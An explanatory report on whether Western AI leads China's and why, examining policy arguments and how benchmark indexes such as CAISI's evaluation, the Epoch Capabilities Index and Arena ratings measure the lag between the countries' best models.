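# The AI race between the West and China: who is ahead, and whether political systems explain it

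## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The United States and China are home to nearly all of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and politicians, executives and journalists routinely describe the competition between them as a race. One popular view is that Western AI research is pulling ahead of China's, and that it is doing so because Western societies are free. On this view, people in the West invent more because they can argue, start companies and move to where the work is. Other people, some of them very well informed, expect China to win. Much of the disagreement arises because the popular view combines claims about test scores, armies and the causes of scientific progress, and good evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another.

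### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given date, so a model can lose that status within a few months even if it doesn't change. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input (a question, a document, a picture) to produce an output. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, put the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters.

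Training means finding good values for those numbers. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's choices between rival answers, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. The finished model is then run to answer customers' requests, which is the service they pay for.

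All of this takes compute (the computing power that specialised chips supply), training data, and researchers who look for ways to get a better model from the same chips and data. Compute also limits what the researchers can do, because they have to test their ideas by training models.

Experts disagree about how much talent, data, algorithms and computing power each matter, and the answer often determines which country appears to be ahead. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) that brain power matters more than computing power. They stressed data for applying AI, which made China the "Saudi Arabia" of the field. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, credited better algorithms with at least half of all progress in his 2024 essay series *Situational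 Awareness*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company that makes the Claude models, ranks computing power first and calls talent, data and algorithms "irrelevant" without enough of it. China's population of 1.4 billion gives it an initial advantage if data matters most, but it starts at a disadvantage if chips do, because US companies design the best ones and US export controls (rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines) limit how many Chinese companies can buy.

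### From AlphaGo to Kimi K3

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Most people in China had been confident that no machine could do this, and Allison and Schmidt describe the match as the country's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which DigiChina translated as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). Under the plan, Chinese AI was to match that of the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some of its technology was to lead the world, and the core industry was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

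Earlier in the document that set the famous 2030 goal, the planners admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top researchers. They wanted the market to dominate and companies to choose the technical route, but they also praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on big undertakings. In July 2026 Xi Jinping put the value of China's core "smart economy" industries at a trillion yuan or more (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). If he meant the same industries as the planners did, China has hit the 2030 revenue target about four years early. However, the labels differ, and revenue can't settle who leads in innovation.

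Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, popularized the story in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that the age of discovery in AI had given way to an age of implementation, which rewards data, engineers and ambitious entrepreneurs, and that China had plenty of all three. Allison and Schmidt drew on the book and turned its argument into a warning. They cited evidence that Chinese consumers spent fifty dollars through mobile payments for every dollar Americans spent, and that Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition contest. They also noted that Chinese start-ups received 50 percent of the venture capital invested in AI that year, while American start-ups received 40 percent.

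Their list lacks a comparison of general-purpose models, which were hardly a product in 2020. They rightly qualified their claim, though. China had the advantage if the coming decade was one of implementation, they wrote, but the United States did if it brought breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning. Large language models were such a breakthrough, and by 2024 many people had stopped worrying about China. Writing that year, Aschenbrenner agreed that China's models were at best equal to those of second-tier US labs, but he thought it could still catch up by building more power stations and data centres and by stealing the algorithms.

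In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than similar US ones and upset stock markets around the world (Associated Press, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, ABC News, 2026). In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported the view that it had "all but erased" the US lead, and the analysts Shen cited thought the gap could shrink to weeks. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth because US companies had released newer models.

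The reactions to Kimi K3 show how loosely people attach causes to these events. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*, collected several. David Sacks, the adviser in the headline, warned about US regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, asked what a trillion dollars of American capital spending had bought, given how much less China had spent. A government can change regulation and immigration rules within a year, so they are a different sort of cause from a free society.

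### The case that democracies should lead, and can

The first argument for wanting democracies to lead in AI is about military power. Aschenbrenner expects AI that far exceeds human ability to be decisive in war, so a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the technology gap that let a US-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground campaign in 1991. Anthropic adds that dictators have always needed people to do the watching and arresting, which has limited repression, and that capable machines would remove this limit. Aschenbrenner also sees a safety benefit, since a government with a two-year lead could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control, while one with a two-month lead would probably race on.

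In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join.

This gives reasons to hope that free countries are better at building AI, but it doesn't show that they are. Aschenbrenner offers the most support for the claim about ability. He expects Western labs to be well ahead by default because they employ much of the key talent and made all of the key breakthroughs of recent years. He thinks this advantage could come to equal a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. Allison and Schmidt add that US companies can recruit from the whole world, while China draws mostly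 on its own population. Aschenbrenner's view of politics can strengthen the case. He believes in freedom because he does not know which values are right, and so trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors. The same reasoning applies fairly naturally to research. A laboratory should waste less time on a failing project if junior staff can tell the director that it is failing.

That mechanism is plausible but is not yet evidence, and not everyone who wants democracies to win is sure of it. Allison and Schmidt called the idea that only free individuals in open societies can advance innovation "an article of faith in the West", and thought that China was putting it in doubt. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy. His strategy also depends on keeping chips away from rivals, which would matter much less if freedom alone produced the lead. Jeffrey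 Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's policy papers to religious doctrine in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, describing an "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". Anthropic also sells models in competition with Chinese companies and would gain from the restrictions it recommends.

### The forecast that China will win

The best-known prediction on the other side came from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. In November 2025, he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) linked the remark to his frustration with new rules that US states were considering. Nolan (2025) listed his other reasons as Western cynicism, export restrictions, and Chinese companies' easy access to energy.

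Jensen Huang softened his claim within hours. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reproduced his statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". A month later, he described Nvidia as "generations ahead" of China in chips and said Chinese energy capacity was going "straight up" (Fortune, 2025).

Huang did not necessarily contradict himself, because a country can be slightly behind and still be likely to win. But he gave no date or measure for his forecast, so nobody can check it. Nolan also noted that Huang may have a vested interest. Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China, which puts its commercial interest roughly opposite to Anthropic's, and the two companies' public positions on export controls differ accordingly.

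### China's stated aims

Chinese officials reject the idea of an AI race, at least in public. AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Xi spoke in similar terms six weeks later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calling for open-source development, AI that stays under human control, respect for different civilisations and recognition of the United Nations' important role. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which in context looks like a complaint about US chip restrictions. He offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

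In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China read China's support for open source as an opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, pointed out that Washington was not the intended audience, and that an offer of access means more to most countries because they have no frontier laboratory. The forum's editors thought Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in the same week looked coordinated with the conference.

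Officials speak differently to a domestic audience. At a Chinese technology summit in April 2026, the leadership's message was that AI must become self-reliant and able to withstand outside pressure, according to Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*. In its 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. Instructions to a bureaucracy are better evidence of aims than a speech to foreign guests, even when the instructions are nine years old. Still, a government can want to lead in AI and also want good relations with many countries.

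### Who "the West" is

In this debate, "the West" means the United States and its democratic allies. Almost all of its frontier models come from US companies, so "US" is the accurate term where the data cover only American firms.

Britain's contribution is large. DeepMind began in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google has owned it since 2014, so tallies by company count its work as American. Aschenbrenner was presumably thinking of DeepMind when he placed the leading laboratories "in the US and the UK". France has Mistral, an independent company that builds open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. European businesses can use them without handing data to an American supplier. Axios also lists Cohere in Canada and several Japanese developers, including Sakana, whose Fugu Ultra system runs on top of US laboratories' models.

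The allies matter more in hardware. Anthropic credits the West's lead in chips to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. So "free societies are ahead" covers one country with several frontier developers, a group of allies that supply essential parts, and other free countries whose companies are not at the frontier.

### Five statements to test

The popular view breaks into five statements:

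1. US models are ahead of Chinese ones.
2. The lead is growing.
3. The competition is an arms race.
4. The two sides develop AI differently.
5. Political culture causes the difference.

Researchers can test whether US models are ahead by giving the same tasks to the best US and Chinese models available on a given date. The result can depend on which tasks they choose. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the top American models at one kind of programming but ranked behind them overall.

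Testing whether the lead is growing requires the same measurement at several dates. It also requires choosing a unit, because a gap measured in test points can widen while the same gap measured in months shrinks.

An arms race, in the strict sense, is a competition in which rival states build up military power in response to each other. Commercial competition between companies does not qualify. Evidence of an arms race would include defence budgets, weapons programmes and signs that each government is reacting to the other. Even people who want the US to win question the word "race". Anthropic objects that it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. The Brookings Institution's podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), hosted by Ryan Hass, included the criticism that the word obscures how different the two countries' strategies are.

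A development model is the way a country funds, directs, regulates and uses AI. The Brookings summary gives the usual contrast, in which private investment drives American AI and state planning drives Chinese AI. That is a fair starting point, but Chinese planners wrote "market-dominant" into their founding document, and the US government decides which chips American companies may sell abroad. Measuring how much the two models differ requires comparing actual funding and rules.

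The statement about political culture is the hardest to test. Political culture here means the lasting institutions and habits that govern speech, rights, dissent and the limits of state power. The two countries differ in political culture, but also in capital, energy, access to chips and ability to attract foreign researchers. Crediting freedom with the lead requires evidence that it contributed something beyond these other factors, or that it produced them.

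According to Anthropic's paper, US systems are at least several months ahead, Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but a shortage of compute holds them back, and without limits on their access to American chips China would have had "all the ingredients" to match or overtake the United States. A reader could accept all of this and conclude that a trade restriction explains the lead. A dictatorship that controlled the best chips could have imposed the same restriction. A defender of the popular view could reply that free societies produced the chip companies and so made the restriction possible. That may be true, but the claim would then be about several decades of semiconductor history in five countries rather than today's AI laboratories, and it could not be confirmed by the scores of current models.

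## Measuring the gap between the best models in months

Test scores can show whether one country leads in AI and by how much, but not why. Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, the number of months since the leader's best model reached the level the follower's best model has now. Months are easier to grasp than test points, and they matter for policy because a government that fears a certain kind of model wants to know how soon its rival will have one.

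An evaluator chooses benchmarks, runs many models on them, including old ones, and puts all the models on one scale. The evaluator then finds when American models passed the level of the best Chinese model and counts the months from that date to the Chinese model's release. If a Chinese model released in July matches an American one from February, China is five months behind. The choices made at each step greatly affect the result. One analyst, working mostly with public data, got lags from just over one month to six months for the same Chinese model.

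### One scale for all the models

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. By then the best models get nearly everything right, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires several tests, and some models must take more than one so that the results can be linked.

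Item Response Theory is a standard way of making that link. Psychologists developed it for exams. A student who gets seven out of ten on a hard paper may know more than one who gets nine out of ten on an easy paper, so the method estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

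p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is one unit lower, 27 percent.

To estimate θ and δ, a computer starts with guesses, calculates how probable the recorded successes and failures would be if the guesses were right, and adjusts the values to make that probability as high as it can. Tasks that even weak models solve get a low difficulty, and models that solve tasks most others fail get a high ability. The formula uses only the difference between θ and δ, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison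 with other scores.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation of the model on 1 May. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out tests, meaning that their tasks are not public and developers can't train on them. One consists of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's abstract reasoning benchmark, which a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI built the other, PortBench, in which models must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the evaluated models solved.

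| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
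| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

On the combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The centre set the scale so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as good (3 to the power of 460/200). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58 percent of the time. On an easy task the two are nearly level, at 90 and 99 percent. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, which roughly triples the odds, so it would solve about 75 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an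 even chance of solving.

On eight of the nine tests in the table, though, GPT-5.5's odds of success are at most about five times V4 Pro's. (On the ninth, OTIS-AIME-2025, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, so its odds have no upper limit.) These factors are smaller partly because each benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, and those that both models almost always solve or almost always fail bring their scores closer together. The estimate is also uncertain, because the centre gives a margin of error of 28 points either way for both models. If the two errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 10 and 16.

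To convert the gap from points to months, the centre looked for American models at V4 Pro's level. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models were also roughly eight months apart. But in DeepSeek's own technical report, on tests the company chose, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

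The table shows which tests account for the other six months. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics, and came within five percentage points of it on two more. It fell 14 to 17 points behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, none of which DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known public tests. The model may also be weaker at unfamiliar puzzles and at long jobs that require tools, because it did badly even on the cyber test, which uses challenges from a university's training platform and isn't one of the two tests that the centre describes as held out. Both explanations could be true, and under either, the two-month figure understates how far V4 Pro is behind.

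### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI, which found US models ahead, is part of the US government, which also restricts chip sales to the Chinese companies whose models CAISI tested. But it is unclear which result an official would want, because a long lag suggests that the restrictions work, while a short one is an argument for tightening them.

The centre says it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to have held the model back. Every model ran with the same supporting software and the same limit on how much text it could use.

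The best evidence against the charge of bias comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government. Its index uses a different set of tests and a different formula, and gives V4 Pro 149.24, against 150 for GPT-5 and 149.33 for GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model. CAISI also placed V4 Pro close to GPT-5, and slightly above GPT-5.4 mini. The two sets of tests overlap, so this isn't wholly independent confirmation, but Epoch AI can't have used PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

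The secrecy of PortBench's tasks is also a problem, because outsiders can't check whether they contain mistakes or happen to suit American models. The centre has promised a full description but hasn't yet published one. If it published the tasks themselves, though, developers could train on them, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of ability. ARC-AGI-2 offers a partial check, because a private foundation wrote it. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 17 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 16 on PortBench.

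The measured gap depends partly on how the benchmarks are weighted. The centre gives each domain the same weight and divides it equally among the benchmarks in that domain. Applied to the nine tests in the table, this method gives a fifth of the weight each to the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2, which are alone in their domains, and a tenth to PortBench. V4 Pro did worst on these three tests, which together carry half the weight. Counting all nine tests equally would bring V4 Pro closer to Opus 4.6, but it would also give a third of the weight to mathematics contests that can hardly tell strong models apart, since every model in the evaluation scored at least 90 percent on them. Weighting the domains equally seems better, though someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably disagree.

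People who care about price may object to the centre's cost comparison, which has no effect on the lag. The centre excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which companies charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The rule is designed to exclude comparisons such as V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, where a customer would see a larger difference in price. But it does compare models of similar ability, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its costs ranged from 53 percent below those of GPT-5.4 mini to 41 percent above.

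### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula that CAISI uses assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The Epoch Capabilities Index drops this assumption. It works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. In the notation used above, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(θ − δ))

where δ is the ability at which a model scores 50 percent and α is the slope. Take two benchmarks of equal difficulty and a model whose ability is one unit above it. With a slope of 1 the model should score 73 percent, and with a slope of 2 it should score 88 percent. A steep benchmark is good at ranking models of similar ability but soon saturates, while a shallow one is useful over a wider range. The computer estimates slopes, difficulties and abilities together, so nobody has to decide by hand how much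 each test should count.

Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 points on its scale and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results. According to its trend analysis, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents nearly four weeks of progress.

The longest record of the gap comes from this index. In an analysis of models released through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in the spring of 2024, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

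Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available on that day, finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, and counts the time since. Two models count as equal if their scores are within one point.

Epoch AI's rule gives V4 Pro a lag of six and a half months rather than eight, even though the index also ranks it beside GPT-5. The rule starts the count in October 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5 at the top with a slightly better version. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives eight and a half months. V4 Pro also may not have been China's best model that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores 151.00 on the index, which puts China as a whole about five months behind at the time. The two Chinese models' margins of error overlap, and Kimi K2.6 might have done worse on held-out tests. Still, eight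 months looks like a sound estimate for V4 Pro and a rather high one for China.

A later analysis by Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. From January to May 2026, the open models were on average four to seven months behind, depending on how the lag is measured. The four-month figure uses a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to have the higher score, the average lag is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months at 14 points a year.

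Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. First, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public tests. Second, leading American laboratories don't always release their best models.

### Kimi K3, from six weeks to six months

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that the model had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot conceded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were better overall, as Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* reported.

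Within days, an analyst writing as scaling01 (2026) estimated the lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, starting with the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old, so these results alone would suggest almost no lag. But 24 of the 35 were vision tests or agentic tests, in which the model carries out a job in many steps. Moonshot had included no cyber or chemistry tests and nothing scaling01 regarded as serious mathematics.

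The analyst then calculated the lag on two independent indexes and in two ways. The first index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 points, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The second is Epoch AI's, for which scaling01 had to estimate Kimi K3's score from the first few results.

| Index | What the months separate | Result in months |
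|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 and the American models just above and below it | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | The trend lines of the two countries | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3 and the American models just above and below it | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The trend lines of the two countries | 6.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the date when Chinese models should match it | 11 |

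The ranges arise because companies release models at intervals, and Kimi K3's score fell between those of two American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, it scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. The gap is therefore 1.6 months if counted from Opus 4.8, the weaker of the two, and 1.2 months if counted from Fable 5. Weighting the two figures by how close each model's score is to Kimi K3's gives about 1.5 months. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

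Trend lines give longer lags on both indexes because they average over earlier Chinese models, which were further behind. They are the better guide if Kimi K3 was a lucky outlier, but they are out of date if it marked a lasting change of pace. One release isn't enough to tell which it was.

The choice of index matters more than the method of counting. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand, and gives 58 percent to agentic tasks and short programming problems. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, and prefers Epoch AI's index for general ability. That seems right, but customers pay for usefulness, and Kimi K3's strength there doesn't seem to come from training on public tests. On a benchmark of office work whose tasks Artificial Analysis keeps fully private, it came second only to Fable 5, with 1543 points to 1574. But on FrontierMath,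 a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. China could therefore have caught up for a programmer who builds web pages but not for a mathematician.

Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.33, almost two points above the 155.53 that scaling01 had used. The American models just above and below it stayed the same, so the lag was still between 4.4 and 5.3 months. But a small change in Kimi K3's score would change this result. Epoch AI counts models within one point of each other as equal, and GPT-5.4 Pro is 1.22 points ahead, which gives a lag of 4.4 months. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point more, the two would have counted as equal, and the lag would have been 2.8 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. The 90 percent margin of error on Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If the American scores are held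 fixed and joined by straight lines, the low end of that range gives a lag of about seven months and the high end just under four.

The measured gap also depends on the date. It grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and China was about seven months behind by Epoch AI's rule. A day later it was 4.4 months behind. Commentators tend to write about the gap in the week of a big Chinese release, when it is smallest, which probably explains some claims that China has caught up.

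### What a forward-looking gap adds

All of these lags depend only on when American models passed the Chinese model's present level, so they wouldn't change if an American company released a far better model tomorrow. For example, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 put it at 161 points on Epoch AI's scale, well above Kimi K3. Including it made no difference to Kimi K3's lag.

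A forward-looking gap takes such models into account, because it is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 extended the trend line of Chinese models until it reached 161 points, which it does on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The wait is less than eight months if counted from the release of Kimi K3, when the analyst made the forecast. Either number is defensible, but if 11 months is compared with a backward-looking lag of five, three of the extra months had already passed when the forecast was made.

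The forecast is also much less certain. Its 90 percent band runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, or roughly 9 to 14 months after the launch. The band leaves out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a range of 158 to 166. Moonshot's trend line, which is steeper than the one for all Chinese models, reaches 161 in December 2026, after 8.6 months. Anthropic's employees had access to some version of the model from 24 February, so counting from that date would add six weeks to the gap.

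Every figure for the gap is based on public release dates, but a company may keep a model to itself for days or months before releasing it. scaling01 thinks American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, partly for safety testing. If so, the published lags are too short. The delay varies from model to model, though, and outsiders seldom learn how long it was.

### The newest models

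The best American models have improved since Kimi K3. Lee reported Epoch AI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places on the index. Neither did Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard the group expects of its employees, so even the top-scoring models still have plenty of room to improve.

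Kimi K3 was 3.7 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra is 4 points above it, which puts the gap between them at just under eight points, or six to seven months of progress at the recent rate. Subtracting Kimi K3's 157 from GPT-6 Astra's 166 gives nine points, but this is less reliable because the scale shifts a little whenever Epoch AI adds results. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 161.06 points in the September data and 162 in Lee's. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method to get better estimates of the uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

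Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described it as the July model with further training. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Kimi K3's 57 came from an older version of the index, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model got worse. The formula scaling01 used to convert these scores to Epoch AI's scale also belongs to the older version, so applying it to the new score would give a false result.

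EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that six weeks later the three-point deficit had grown to 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models. It also reported that on another index, Progress Index v1, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of an American model within 93 days. A lag of about three months and a deficit of 11 points can both be correct when the leader has just improved sharply.

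Safety measures can also affect the measured gap, a problem that no statistical method can remove. Before publishing the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that break into other software (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Cyber tests make up a fifth of the score in an evaluation like CAISI's. CAISI could therefore find a longer Chinese lag partly because Moonshot had made its model safer to release.

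## Why other measurements disagree and whether the gap is growing

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and puts the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent. On 1 May CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind, and in October Bloomberg's analysts put China about 3 percent behind. Most of this disagreement comes from the units, because a few months of progress can look like a tiny percentage. Some of the percentages also have no clear meaning.

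### Arena ratings and the 2.7 percent gap

The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations rate players. If two models are d points apart and nobody votes for a tie, the higher-rated one should win this share of the votes:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

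In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point difference, voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

Stanford HAI got 2.7 percent by dividing the 39-point gap by the lower rating, 1,464. But only differences between ratings matter, as on CAISI's scale, so the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the two ratings would be 503 and 464 and people would vote as before, but the gap would be 8.4 percent. If it added 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 1.6 percent.

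Dividing by such large numbers also makes almost every model look close to the leader. In May 2023 GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a small and clearly weaker open-weight model, by 174 points, a gap of 15.2 percent. At that gap, voters should still have preferred Vicuna's answer 27 percent of the time. In March 2026 France's Mistral was 6 percent behind the leader and less than 1 percent behind DeepSeek. Many chatbot requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose by taste.

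Companies may also be able to tune their models to the site. In an analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on Arena-based tests. They also warned that companies can test model variants privately.

The ratings can still be converted into a rough time lag. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap equals about five months. Epoch AI's index showed a similar lag for China in April, so the Stanford data fit the other measurements fairly well, although the phrase "effectively closed" does not.

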